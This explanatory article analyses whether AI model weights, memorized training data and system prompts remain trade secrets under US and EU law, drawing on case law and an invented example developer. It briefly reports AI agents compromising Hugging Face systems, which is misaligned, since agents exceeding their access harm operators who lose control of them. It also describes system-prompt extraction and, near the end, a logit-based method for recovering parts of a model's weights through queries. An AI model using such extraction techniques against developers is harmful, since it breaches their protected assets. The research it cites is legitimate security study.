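# Whether AI Model Weights and Memorized Training Data Stay Trade Secrets After Release, Leaks or Queries

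## What trade secret law protects and what a model contains

Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret and takes reasonable care to do so. AI developers rely on it to protect much of what goes into a model, especially the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Whether the weights, or the training data memorized in them, still qualify after publication, a leak or public queries depends on which information the developer claims and how it got out. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download loses trade secret protection for them but may keep it for the method that produced them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled directly on most of these questions for AI models, so many of the answers rely on analogies to older cases.

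### The legal definition

Two sets of statutes govern trade secrets in the United States, and they differ very little. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA). Congress drew on it for the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets owners sue in federal court, and Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes the substance of the two as almost identical. The federal definition is section 1839(3) of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. It reaches "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, among them formulas, compilations, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. Such information is a trade secret if:

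- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
- it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily ascertain it through proper means.

The second condition combines value with secrecy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, separates the two in its model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, which lists three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy.

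A model will rarely fail the value requirement. Sprankling cites a leading restatement of the law under which the information need only give an advantage that is "more than trivial", and weights that are expensive to train easily do. Secrecy is harder to establish, and it depends on what is known to people who could make money from the information, which in practice means competitors. (Until 2016 the federal text referred to "the public" instead.) Information that is "readily ascertainable" to them does not qualify either, but neither statute defines the term. On Sprankling's reading, most courts ask how much time, effort and expense a defendant would need to acquire or reproduce the information. Sprankling expects judges to start measuring that effort by what an AI system could do rather than a person, in which case some existing secrets would lapse through no fault of their owners.

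EU law is similar. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that the information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information is secret if it is not, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of ...", generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant circles. That wording suits model weights particularly well, because the arrangement of billions of numbers can be secret even though no single number is. The American text has much the same effect because it lists "compilations".

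The owner of a valid trade secret has a claim only against misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret in a way the law forbids. Misappropriation usually involves improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. Section 1839(6) excludes from improper means both independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is the study of a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A rival who finds the same information unaided may therefore use it freely. Sprankling describes such a rival as in effect a co-owner, and the preamble to the Directive rejects any exclusive right in the information. This freedom probably matters more for methods than for weights, because two laboratories may well discover the same training technique but are very unlikely to produce the same weights, since training starts from random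 numbers.

Trade secret protection has no fixed term. It could in principle last forever, but it can also end at any time. A patent lasts twenty years and, unlike a trade secret, binds even a competitor who had the same idea independently. Owners don't have to register trade secrets, so nobody can look up whether one exists, and the owner and its rivals can only guess until a court rules. The law also does not require a human creator. Sprankling finds nothing in the UTSA or the DTSA that restricts who or what may develop a secret, which helps a developer whose most valuable asset came out of an automated process.

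### What is inside a model

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains weights using the function 2*x* + 5, which has the structure *ax* + *b* and the parameters 2 and 5. Changing the parameters to 4 and 7 changes the function's outputs but not its structure. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, also has a structure, called its architecture, and billions of parameters, called its weights. The weights start out random. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the expected ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

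Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which needs separate software to run. For practical purposes, anyone who has this file has the model. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that someone with the weights can usually rewrite the software without much difficulty.

Developers let people use models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own computers and offer an API, an interface through which customers send queries and receive outputs. Or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. Downloaded weights are hard to take back, and the Copyright Office reported in May 2025 that users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. Some companies do something in between. Apple, for instance, has designed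 models to run on its customers' devices. The software contains the weights, but Apple does not invite customers to copy them.

Outsiders can learn from a model without receiving its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Researchers at Stanford built a compact model called Alpaca by training Llama, whose weights were open, on answers collected from ChatGPT. Distillation has since become the subject of a trade dispute. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) records public allegations by OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled American models on a large scale, and argues that the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the original model.

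A model has memorized a training example when its weights encode the example so that the model can reproduce at least part of it. How often this happens is disputed, but the Copyright Office reasons that if a model produces a near-exact copy of a training example that was not in the prompt, the weights must contain the example in some form. Extraction means recovering weights or memorized data, either by querying the model or by examining its weights.

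### What a developer can claim

"The model" is too vague a description for a trade secret claim, because a developer can claim at least six different things, and each can become public without the others. The table shows what outsiders get through an API alone and what they get with the weights file.

| Item | What API customers get | What a holder of the weights file gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing directly | All of them |
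| Architecture | Nothing directly | Most of it, since the numbers come arranged by layer |
| Training method | Nothing directly | The result, without the steps that led to it |
| Training data | Whatever the model reproduces from memory | The same, with unlimited attempts and no developer watching |
| System prompt | The text, if a user manages to coax it out | Nothing, since the prompt is separate text |
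| Behaviour | The answers to their own queries | Any answer the model can give |

Practitioners consider the trade secret claim to unreleased weights strong. The law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that frontier weights and proprietary training methods "comfortably satisfy" the statutory definition. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, notes in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that OpenAI published the weights of its open model but withheld those of its other ChatGPT models, as a company would if it regarded them as secrets. Such conduct shows what a company wants to protect, but it does not settle whether the company has taken enough care to protect it.

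The training method includes the developer's choices about which data to use, in what order, how to filter it and which settings to run. Henderson and Lemley describe curating data as often taking significant human effort and judgement. The weights file does not contain these choices. A developer can therefore publish its weights and still sue an employee who takes the training method to a competitor, provided that the method has stayed secret.

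Most training data comes from the public internet, and a web page does not become secret when a developer copies it. The developer may still claim its particular selection as a secret compilation. It has a stronger claim to private data, because each record may be secret as well as the collection.

The system prompt is a short set of instructions that the developer writes to guide how the model responds to users. Customers can sometimes get the model to repeat it. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, nevertheless calls its prompt a "crown jewel" trade secret and has sued two competitors, Pathway Medical and Doximity, for allegedly trying to extract it with crafted queries. Doximity then bought Pathway, and by late October 2025 only the case against Doximity remained.

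Behaviour is the weakest of the six as an ordinary secret, because the developer sells it. Customers see the answers, and several developers' terms give them whatever rights exist in those answers. Beck Reed Riden calls the status of outputs the harder question. The argument for protection is that the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", a phrase the firm quotes from another analysis, meaning everything the model has learned rather than any one reply. But a competitor who pays for access and studies the replies looks much like someone who buys a product to see how it works.

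### Why developers rely on secrecy

Software companies normally have copyright as well, and it survives publication, but Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably uncopyrightable in the United States. The Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work, whereas an automated process sets the value of each weight. The Copyright Act also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are functional. A developer could argue instead that its weights are a compilation of its training data, but compilations need creative selection, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated scraping and filtering supply enough of it. The argument would also be uncomfortable for a developer to make, because authors who sue AI companies argue that models contain copies of their training data.

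There is a respectable argument that copyright protects weights. Courts treat copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as infringement even though people cannot read it, and a person who downloads weights copies them just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), a paper on copyright and model weights, leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors. The answer could change as developers gain finer control over what a model learns. The objection that weights are functional looks more durable, and the Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* rates it the harder one to overcome under EU law too.

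The same post proposes an alternative that exists only in Europe. EU law gives the maker of a database a separate right to prevent others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, for a renewable term of fifteen years. According to the post, a weights file could count as a database. It is harder to show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, because the EU's Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating them, and training arguably creates the weights. Only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right, so it would not protect an American laboratory.

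Patents also have drawbacks. Hrdy mentions publication in as little as eighteen months, doubts about eligibility, narrow scope, and the difficulty of detecting infringement inside a competitor's systems. Chambers's *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* accordingly assigns code to copyright, eligible methods to patents, and weights, datasets and prompts to trade secrecy. A novelist still owns the copyright after a manuscript leaks, but a developer whose weights lose their secrecy may have only its contracts left. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of use bind at most the people who dealt with the company, so they do not bind a stranger who gets the material elsewhere.

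### The example developer

To make the tests easier to follow, the sections below apply them to an invented company, called the example developer, that has trained three models.

- Model A is available only through an API. Its weights have never left the company's control.
- Model B is an open-weight model. The company published its weights under a licence.
- Model C went to 40 research groups under signed agreements. Its weights then appeared on a public file-sharing site.

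The company trained all three models partly on the same 200,000 private, annotated clinical notes. It has not published the notes, but anyone who has the weights of Model B or Model C also has whatever those models memorized from them. Customers of Model A can try to extract the same material through queries. The example assumes the company holds the notes lawfully. Section 1839(4) defines the owner of a trade secret as the person with rightful title to it or a licence in it, so a developer that took the notes without permission could not claim them as its own trade secret, even if it guarded them carefully.

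## Checking whether the owner took reasonable measures

Information is not a trade secret unless its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, no matter how valuable it is or how badly the defendant behaved. The DTSA gives judges little guidance on what counts as reasonable, so they have worked it out case by case, mostly in disputes about factories, drawings and ordinary software. Five opinions contain most of the reasoning that a court would apply to model weights. All five were decided without a trial, on whether a claim could go ahead or whether the owner should get an injunction at the start of the case, so they are less useful for predicting who would win at trial.

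### Reasonable care and perfect security

In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), the federal appeals court for Texas let DuPont's claim proceed against two photographers who had taken aerial pictures of a chemical plant it was building in Beaumont, Texas. They took the pictures in March 1969 for a client they refused to name. DuPont planned to make methanol at the plant by a secret, unpatented process. Parts of the process were visible from directly above, and DuPont said that a skilled person could deduce the rest from the pictures. The photographers answered that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and betrayed nobody's confidence. The World Intellectual Property Organization reprints the decision in its collection of judgments.

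The judges held that a competitor may study a finished product or do its own research, but may not take a process from a discoverer who is taking reasonable precautions. DuPont had met that standard. The finished building would have hidden much of the process, and roofing the construction site would have been enormously expensive just to prevent "a school boy's trick". Owners may have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but the court did not require an "impenetrable fortress" or protection against spying that they could not have anticipated, detected or prevented.

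*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), also in WIPO's collection, was a harder case because the owner had been somewhat careless. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and, when it needed replacement parts, sent independent machine shops detailed drawings showing materials, tolerances and manufacturing methods. Two former Rockwell employees joined DEV, a competitor, one of them after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. Rockwell sued and found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession.

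Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault inside a building with restricted entry. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out, and the machine shops signed agreements too. But engineers and shops could make copies. Rockwell never enforced the clause that required shops to return the drawings, and it let even unsuccessful bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies circulated outside the vault. The trial court concluded that Rockwell had no secrets left and dismissed the case.

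The Seventh Circuit reversed. Judge Richard Posner gave two reasons why courts consider an owner's precautions. First, precautions are evidence. The more carefully an owner guards something, the less likely it is that a competitor obtained it honestly, and few owners spend money guarding worthless information. DEV could not name a lawful source for the drawings, so a jury could infer theft. Second, precautions affect the remedy. If an owner has let its secret pass into the public domain, a thief took only what it could have had for free, and damages would be a windfall for the owner.

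Precautions cost money and slow people down. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the machine shops could not have made the parts. Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", and except in extreme cases, it should take a trial to decide whether more security would have been worth the expense and delay.

Two smaller points in the opinion help AI developers. First, the court held that Rockwell's secret drawings did not lose protection when it gave customers assembly drawings, which showed how to put a press together. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes the weights of one model has not given up the weights of another. Second, Rockwell had stamped the same confidentiality notice on both kinds of drawing, and DEV argued that claiming too much should forfeit everything. Posner rejected this argument because owners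 would then risk losing their rights by marking too many documents as well as too few.

A breach does not by itself prove that the precautions were unreasonable. Nearly every trade secret lawsuit begins with information that got out, so if a leak were enough to defeat the claim, almost no owner could win. *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?*, an article by the law firm SLW on trade secrets and cheap reverse engineering, gives the example of Motorola. Its competitor Hytera recruited Motorola engineers, who took thousands of documents and the source code for Motorola's digital radios. Motorola still won damages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the judgment in 2024.

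A leak draws attention to how the information got out. None of the five opinions depends on an owner having known of a gap and ignored it. But the DuPont court excused owners only from guarding against spying they could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented, so an owner that had been warned about a particular weakness would find it hard to use that excuse.

### Sharing the secret with people who owe no duty

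Courts are much harder on owners that give people access without asking them to keep what they learn confidential. Turret Labs licensed Dock EnRoll, its program for scheduling air cargo and paying the fees, to Lufthansa's cargo business, which decided who could log in. Turret Labs alleged that a competitor, CargoSprint, got access by posing as a freight forwarder and then copied the software. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the claim, even though the complaint described servers in monitored cages, a data centre with restricted entry, and passwords.

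Turret Labs' alleged secret consisted mostly of what the software did, which every user could see. For secrets of that kind, the judges said, whether the measures were reasonable will often depend on who gets access and what they have promised. Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any user owed it a duty of confidentiality, or that Lufthansa had to limit access to people who did. Locked servers were "largely irrelevant" if Lufthansa could let a competitor in. Turret Labs also suggested that CargoSprint had hacked further into the system, but did not explain how any of its precautions might have stopped that.

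The order does not bind later courts, though it drew on appeals court decisions from elsewhere. The Eighth Circuit had rejected a claim by a company that shared its information with a third party that had no duty to keep it confidential. The Ninth Circuit had accepted the precautions of a software company that encrypted its source code and required licensees to agree to confidentiality.

In *Broker Genius Inc. v. Zalta et al* (2017), Judge Sidney Stein applied the same principle to an owner that did have a contract with its users. Broker Genius had spent about $4 million on software that automatically adjusts the prices of resold tickets. One of its customers sent annotated screenshots to a freelance programmer, who built a competing product in four months for an initial $6,000. Stein thought that Broker Genius was very likely to prove a breach of its licence, but he refused an injunction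 because the features in dispute were probably not trade secrets.

Broker Genius's employees signed nondisclosure agreements, its users needed passwords, and an outside auditor had found no major security flaws. But the company showed the interface to every customer and spent hours training them in how everything worked, without marking any of the material as confidential. About 60 percent of customers had agreed only to the online terms of use, which one person at each firm accepted by ticking a box, although some customers had as many as 120 employees. Anyone who wanted to read the terms later had to go to Broker Genius's website.

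Stein accepted that the terms were a binding contract. They barred users from copying, displaying or reverse engineering the software, but did not require users to keep anything secret. He pointed out that the ban on copying and display closely followed the language of the Copyright Act, which protects works that everyone can see. The contracts that had preserved secrets in earlier cases all expressly mentioned confidentiality or nondisclosure. In his view, an owner who claims that something every customer can see is secret is making a counterintuitive claim, and should do something extra to tell customers, such as showing a reminder at each login.

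The company had also published a patent application, shown screenshots of an earlier version at a trade show and given short demonstrations to prospective buyers. Stein did not think these disclosures had destroyed the secrets, because each showed only part of the product, but he took them as a sign that Broker Genius had not regarded the features as secret until it sued. Broker Genius also claimed its source code as a secret, but conceded that there was no evidence the defendants had ever seen it.

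An AI developer has the same gap if its terms of use ban reverse engineering but don't mention confidentiality. The omission only slightly weakens a trade secret claim over the weights, which customers never see, but it greatly weakens a claim over the model's behaviour.

### What an owner must show at the start of a case

The most recent of the five opinions is more favorable to owners. In *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd v. Mayer*, Judge Stephanie Thacker (2025) wrote for the Fourth Circuit in a dispute over software that priced insurance for nursing homes. The insurer alleged that three of its officers had taken the software to a new competitor. To show that it had taken reasonable measures, it relied on its employment contracts, which contained a confidentiality clause and a clause giving the company ownership of its employees' inventions. The trial court found this insufficient. The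 Fourth Circuit disagreed and held that a confidentiality agreement can be enough at the pleading stage, when judges take the owner's allegations as true.

Thacker acknowledged that owners often allege more protective measures. The insurer Allstate had identified in its contracts which information was confidential, let only certain agents see it, used passwords and cut off access when an agent left. Ahern Rentals had nondisclosure agreements and policies that barred employees from publishing secrets by email or on social media. She saw no reason to require these additional measures.

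*Sherbrooke* and *Turret Labs* can be reconciled because the officers in *Sherbrooke* had signed contracts, whereas nobody in *Turret Labs* had promised anything. Trial courts still disagree about cases in between. In July 2026 a federal court in Virginia allowed a claim against an employee who had never signed a nondisclosure agreement. Crowell's *No Employee NDA?*, a law firm's note on the ruling, stresses that courts look at the measures as a whole. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a 2025 case that came out the other way. A car dealership had relied on firewalls, usernames, passwords and its employees' duty of loyalty, and the judge found this insufficient, noting that the dealership had not identified any specific nondisclosure agreement. Greenberg Traurig's *trade secrets year in review 2025* calls that year's decisions on reasonable measures mixed.

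The table lists precautions that have helped owners, with the limits that the same body of cases places on them.

| Precaution | Owner that relied on it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | Sherbrooke, with nothing else except an inventions clause | Broker Genius's terms failed because they restricted copying and did not require secrecy |
| Limits on access | Rockwell, with its vault and restricted building | Of little use to Turret Labs, which left the choice of users to a licensee that owed no secrecy |
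| Encryption | The software company in the Ninth Circuit case, together with agreements | Protects only what the product does not show its users |
| Marking | Rockwell, which stamped its drawings | Stein considered notices strong evidence of care, but neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Records of access | Rockwell, whose engineers signed drawings out | Nobody tracked the copies they then made |
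| Staff policies and exit procedures | Allstate and Ahern Rentals | Both also had signed agreements |
| Enforcement | Rockwell, whose guard caught an employee with drawings | Rockwell never collected the machine shops' copies, which left its care open to dispute |

### Applying the test to weights

Weights are in one respect easier to guard than Rockwell's drawings, because a machine shop needed the drawing to make a part, but API customers can use a model without receiving the weights file. Few people need a copy of the weights, so a court may well expect the developer to let only a few people have one.

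**Staff.** A signed agreement may be enough to start a lawsuit, as *Sherbrooke* shows, but a developer with a very valuable file would be unwise to rely on that alone. Ghiam and Pauling (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*, advise companies to decide which parts of a model they consider secret, limit access to people who need it for their work, and monitor how those people use it. They also recommend hidden marks or fingerprints to help trace stolen copies, and a procedure for making departing employees return or destroy what they have. These are practitioners' recommendations, and no court has required any of them for a model to be protected.

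Developers increasingly have to control software as well as people. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* responds to an incident in which AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits as part of protecting trade secrets. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement owes a duty of secrecy even if the access controls fail. An agent presumably cannot owe one, so a developer that lets agents read its weights could cite only the technical limits as reasonable measures for controlling them.

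**Cloud hosts.** Many developers run their models on another company's computers. The host is in a position like Lufthansa's, because it controls the machines and its staff may be able to reach the file. After *Turret Labs*, the developer should have a contract in which the host promises secrecy, limits its own employees' access and admits only people who have made the same promise. Encrypting the stored file also helps, although the host's machines must normally decrypt it to run the model.

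**Outside evaluators.** Developers sometimes give weights to researchers who test a model for safety or performance. *Rockwell* is good authority that showing a secret to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose does not forfeit it, and that the recipients take on a duty of confidence. But the duty has to last as long as the secret. Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, cites *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices*, a 2024 First Circuit decision in which the claim failed because the agreement no longer restricted the defendant's use of the information. A secrecy clause that expires after two years would create the same problem for weights that are still valuable after that.

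Developers should also be more reluctant than Rockwell was to leave copies with outsiders. Rockwell had a business reason to let the shops keep its drawings, since they would need them again when it reordered a part. An evaluator that has finished its tests has no similar need for the weights, and often it could have run the tests through an API without holding the file.

Companies that supply or annotate training data may see the data before the developer does. The Eighth Circuit's rule about third parties with no obligation of confidence applies directly to these vendors. If the contract does not stop a vendor from showing the same records to other clients, the developer will struggle to claim that those records are secret, however well it protects its own copy. The weights do not have this problem because the vendor never has them.

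**Customers.** A missing confidentiality clause matters a great deal if customers run the model on their own machines. Even then, wide distribution does not by itself end trade secret protection. In 1971, a Delaware court accepted that a computer manufacturer could keep its design drawings secret while supplying them to many buyers, because its contracts and notices on the drawings required confidentiality. A model's owner would likewise need a promise of confidentiality from each customer.

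### Rulings on AI systems

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer took reasonable care of its model weights. The nearest ruling, *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, concerns a user. Early in 2026, a federal court in California dismissed the claim of a woman who had developed what she called her trade secrets by typing them into ChatGPT. SLW explains that the terms of service gave OpenAI rights over what she typed and OpenAI had no obligation to keep it secret, so any trade secret was lost. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and SLW warns against reading much into the case. But the decision follows the ordinary rule that a trade secret is lost when its owner shares it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, and that rule would also apply to an engineer who pastes a confidential training recipe into a competitor's public chatbot.

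A much more prominent case was dismissed without a ruling on the owner's precautions, because the rulings concerned the defendant's conduct. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets through eight employees who changed jobs at around the same time. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports the judge's view that asking new employees about their previous work is not the same as encouraging them to steal. She dismissed the claims for good on June 15, 2026, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MTO Secures Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims Against OpenAI* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's lawyers.

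OpenEvidence listed its precautions in its suit against Pathway, but the case ended before the court ruled on them. They included encryption, training the model to resist malicious prompts, employee confidentiality agreements, physical security, and terms of use that prohibited prompt injection (inputs crafted to make a model disregard its instructions). This list is longer than the one that satisfied the Fourth Circuit, but the model was allegedly still vulnerable to almost direct requests for the secret.

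### Secrets that a model reveals when prompted

A defendant can argue that a secret was never reasonably guarded if the product reveals it to anyone who asks. Recovering source code from ordinary commercial software takes skill and time because customers receive object code. A language model is built to give full and helpful answers, so extracting its secrets is much easier. The Weil lawyers writing in Chambers think that whatever a model reveals to a user with only legitimate credentials, curiosity and patience could well count as readily ascertainable. They add that if anyone can easily obtain the credentials, defendants will say that access was effectively unrestricted. Pathway, for instance, allegedly got in with a health care provider's identification number. *Turret Labs* supports the defendant's argument, since the security of the servers made no difference there once users could see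 the secret in the product itself.

Owners can reply that courts have generally given credit for passwords, encryption and contractual restrictions without asking whether a clever person could get past them. A user who breaks the terms of use to extract a prompt may also have used improper means, which would make the ease of extraction matter less. *duPont v. Christopher* supports the owners here. The court acknowledged that photographing an open construction site from the air was easy, but it still protected DuPont because of how much it would have cost to guard against it.

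The reply is persuasive when a trick is new or when extracting the secret takes a determined effort. It is much less persuasive when an ordinary question is enough, because the developer is then in nearly the same position as Broker Genius, which showed its supposed secrets to every customer. A developer also can no longer call prompt injection unforeseeable, as DuPont could perhaps call the aeroplane. Terms of use help only if they are drafted properly. On Stein's reasoning, a clause that forbids extraction without saying that the underlying material is confidential may support a claim for breach of contract but do little to establish a trade secret.

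Developers would be sensible to plan for a higher standard than nondisclosure agreements and passwords. According to Chambers, courts may come to expect companies to test their models against prompt injection and extraction, keep back-end instructions separate from what users can see, log interactions, limit what credentials can access, and document how they responded when a model revealed something it should not have. Testing also creates a risk, because a developer that learns its model reproduces private records and releases it without a fix has created strong evidence against itself. But a developer that never tests can hardly claim to have been careful, so it is safer testing and acting on the results.

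This argument applies much more to system prompts and memorized training data than to the weights file, where the traditional questions about staff, hosts and contracts are still the important ones.

### The example developer's precautions

Suppose all the example developer's employees have signed confidentiality agreements, only engineers who need the weights can copy them, and the company logs each copy. Its cloud host has promised secrecy. The API terms for Model A prohibit extraction but do not mention confidentiality. The 40 research groups that received Model C agreed to keep the weights secret and to delete them when their projects ended. The company sent every group an identical file and never checked whether anyone had deleted it.

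Model A's weights would probably pass the test easily. Model C's probably would too, since Rockwell got its case to a jury with looser control over far more copies, and the leak does not prove carelessness. But because the files were identical, it would be hard to find out which group was responsible, and a court might ask why the company did not mark them. Whether the leaked weights are still secret is a separate question. For Model B, the precautions protect only the training method and the original clinical notes.

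| Precaution | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agreements, access limits and logs | Strong | Strong for the training method, irrelevant to the published weights | Strong |
| Cloud host's promise of secrecy | Strong | Irrelevant to the published weights | Strong |
| Control over outsiders who hold the file | Strong, because there are none | None | Fair: signed agreements with all 40 groups, but no check on deletion |
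| Ability to trace a leaked copy | Fair: logs, but no marks in the file | None | Weak: identical files |
| Protection of clinical notes memorized in the weights | Fair if the company has tested for leaks and fixed them, otherwise weak | None | Fair, through the same 40 agreements |
| Weakest point | API terms that do not require confidentiality | Publication of the weights | No way to tell whose copy leaked |

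## Checking whether the weights can be worked out from queries

A developer can guard its weights file well and still lose the secret if customers can calculate the weights from the model's answers. Trade secret law lets people study a product to learn how it works, so a customer who did this honestly could keep the result, use it or publish it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have done this with a large commercial model. But researchers have recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20, and during 2026 researchers began to recover complete building blocks of the type that large language models use.

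### Why the law allows reverse engineering

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not override Ohio's trade secret law, largely because trade secret protection is so much weaker than a patent. A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Several employees left for a new company, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within a year. Bicron argued that Ohio's law conflicted with patent law, which protects inventors only if they publish their inventions. But unlike a patent owner, a trade secret owner has no claim against people who invent the same thing themselves or work it out from the finished product. Chief Justice Burger wrote that trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve", so few people with a patentable invention would rely on it instead of a patent.

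*Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) limits how far states can restrict reverse engineering. Florida had made it illegal to copy a boat hull by using it to make a mould, even if the hull was unpatented. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the public is free to copy unpatented products on open sale, and that the threat of reverse engineering encourages inventors to make things good enough to patent. A state that banned everyone from reverse engineering publicly available AI models would probably face the same objection.

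In *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to people who had pooled what they learned. Chicago Lock made tubular locks and kept a confidential list that matched each serial number to a key code. Locksmiths who picked the locks for customers wrote down the codes. Victor Fanberg and his father Morris, also locksmiths, collected these notes from colleagues and published them in a book that let readers look up a serial number and cut the key. The court found nothing improper in this. The buyer of a lock may examine it and publish what he finds, and the locksmiths owed duties to their customers, not to the manufacturer. API customers who each learned a small part of a model could make the same argument for pooling their findings. Their position is weaker in one respect, because API customers, unlike the lock buyers, have usually accepted terms of use.

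The federal statute's exclusion of reverse engineering, in section 1839(6)(B), also covers "any other lawful means of acquisition". The UTSA's official comment allows reverse engineering too, but only if the person obtained the product fairly, for example by buying it on the open market. A competitor who opened an account under a false name might fail that condition, even if its queries were ordinary.

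EU law gives contracts a clearer role. Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive allows people to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. They may also do this with a product they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. Recital 16, in the preamble, describes reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that national law may restrict such agreements.

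The recital differs slightly from the article because, on a natural reading, the article mentions a duty only in connection with possession. A customer of a public API could therefore argue that a ban on reverse engineering makes no difference. The developer could cite the recital, or reply that API customers never receive a "product or object" to study. The American statute has no wording on contracts at this point, and whether breaching a contract term can make querying improper is a separate dispute.

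### Liability and secrecy are different questions

People often confuse the question of whether someone who reverse engineered information is liable with the question of whether the information is so easy to obtain that it is not secret. If it is not secret, the owner has no trade secret claim against anyone, including a thief.

| | Others could readily obtain the information by proper means | Others could not |
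|---|---|---|
| **The defendant used proper means** | No trade secret and no liability | A valid trade secret, but this defendant is not liable |
| **The defendant used improper means** | No trade secret, although other laws may apply | A valid trade secret, and the defendant is liable |

In the lock case, picking locks one at a time was slow, so a burglar who copied Chicago Lock's list before the Fanbergs published their book would have had little chance of arguing that the codes were not secret. A burglar who copied it afterwards could have argued that any locksmith could buy the same codes. The Fanbergs were never liable, because they had done nothing improper.

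Secrecy in this sense depends on whether the information is "readily ascertainable". The UTSA's comment lists as examples information in trade journals, reference books and other published materials, and products that are easy to copy as soon as they reach the market. If reverse engineering is lengthy and expensive, the person who does it can also hold the result as a trade secret. Two companies can then own the same secret, and both lose it if either one publishes it. California left the phrase out of its definition, so a defendant there has to raise ease of discovery as a defence.

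Whether information is readily ascertainable depends partly on whether the means of getting it are proper, because the statutes count only discovery by *proper* means. If the only cheap way to get information involves fraud or theft, that does not make the information readily ascertainable. But reverse engineering does not become improper because it is difficult, even if a rival spends five years and $50 million on it.

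Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* warns, as Sprankling does, that more information may become readily ascertainable as AI tools improve, because they can now do in minutes some work that used to take specialists a long time. Whether model weights could become readily ascertainable depends on what a customer can learn by sending queries.

### Why output scores reveal part of a model

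A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain about 100,000 tokens, but the model calculates all their scores from a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state, which might have 4,096 entries. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

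The model's last step is a multiplication, *scores* = *W* × *h*, where *h* is the hidden state and *W* is the final layer, a table of weights with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Because *h* contains only 4,096 numbers, the 100,000 scores cannot vary independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden state of one number. If its three scores are plotted as a point in space, every possible output falls on a single line.

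In the same way, every output of the larger model falls within a space of 4,096 dimensions. If someone collects full sets of scores for many different prompts, then after about 4,096 sets, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets it takes to reach this point reveals the hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on an open model with a width of 2,048 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and their estimate was off by one.

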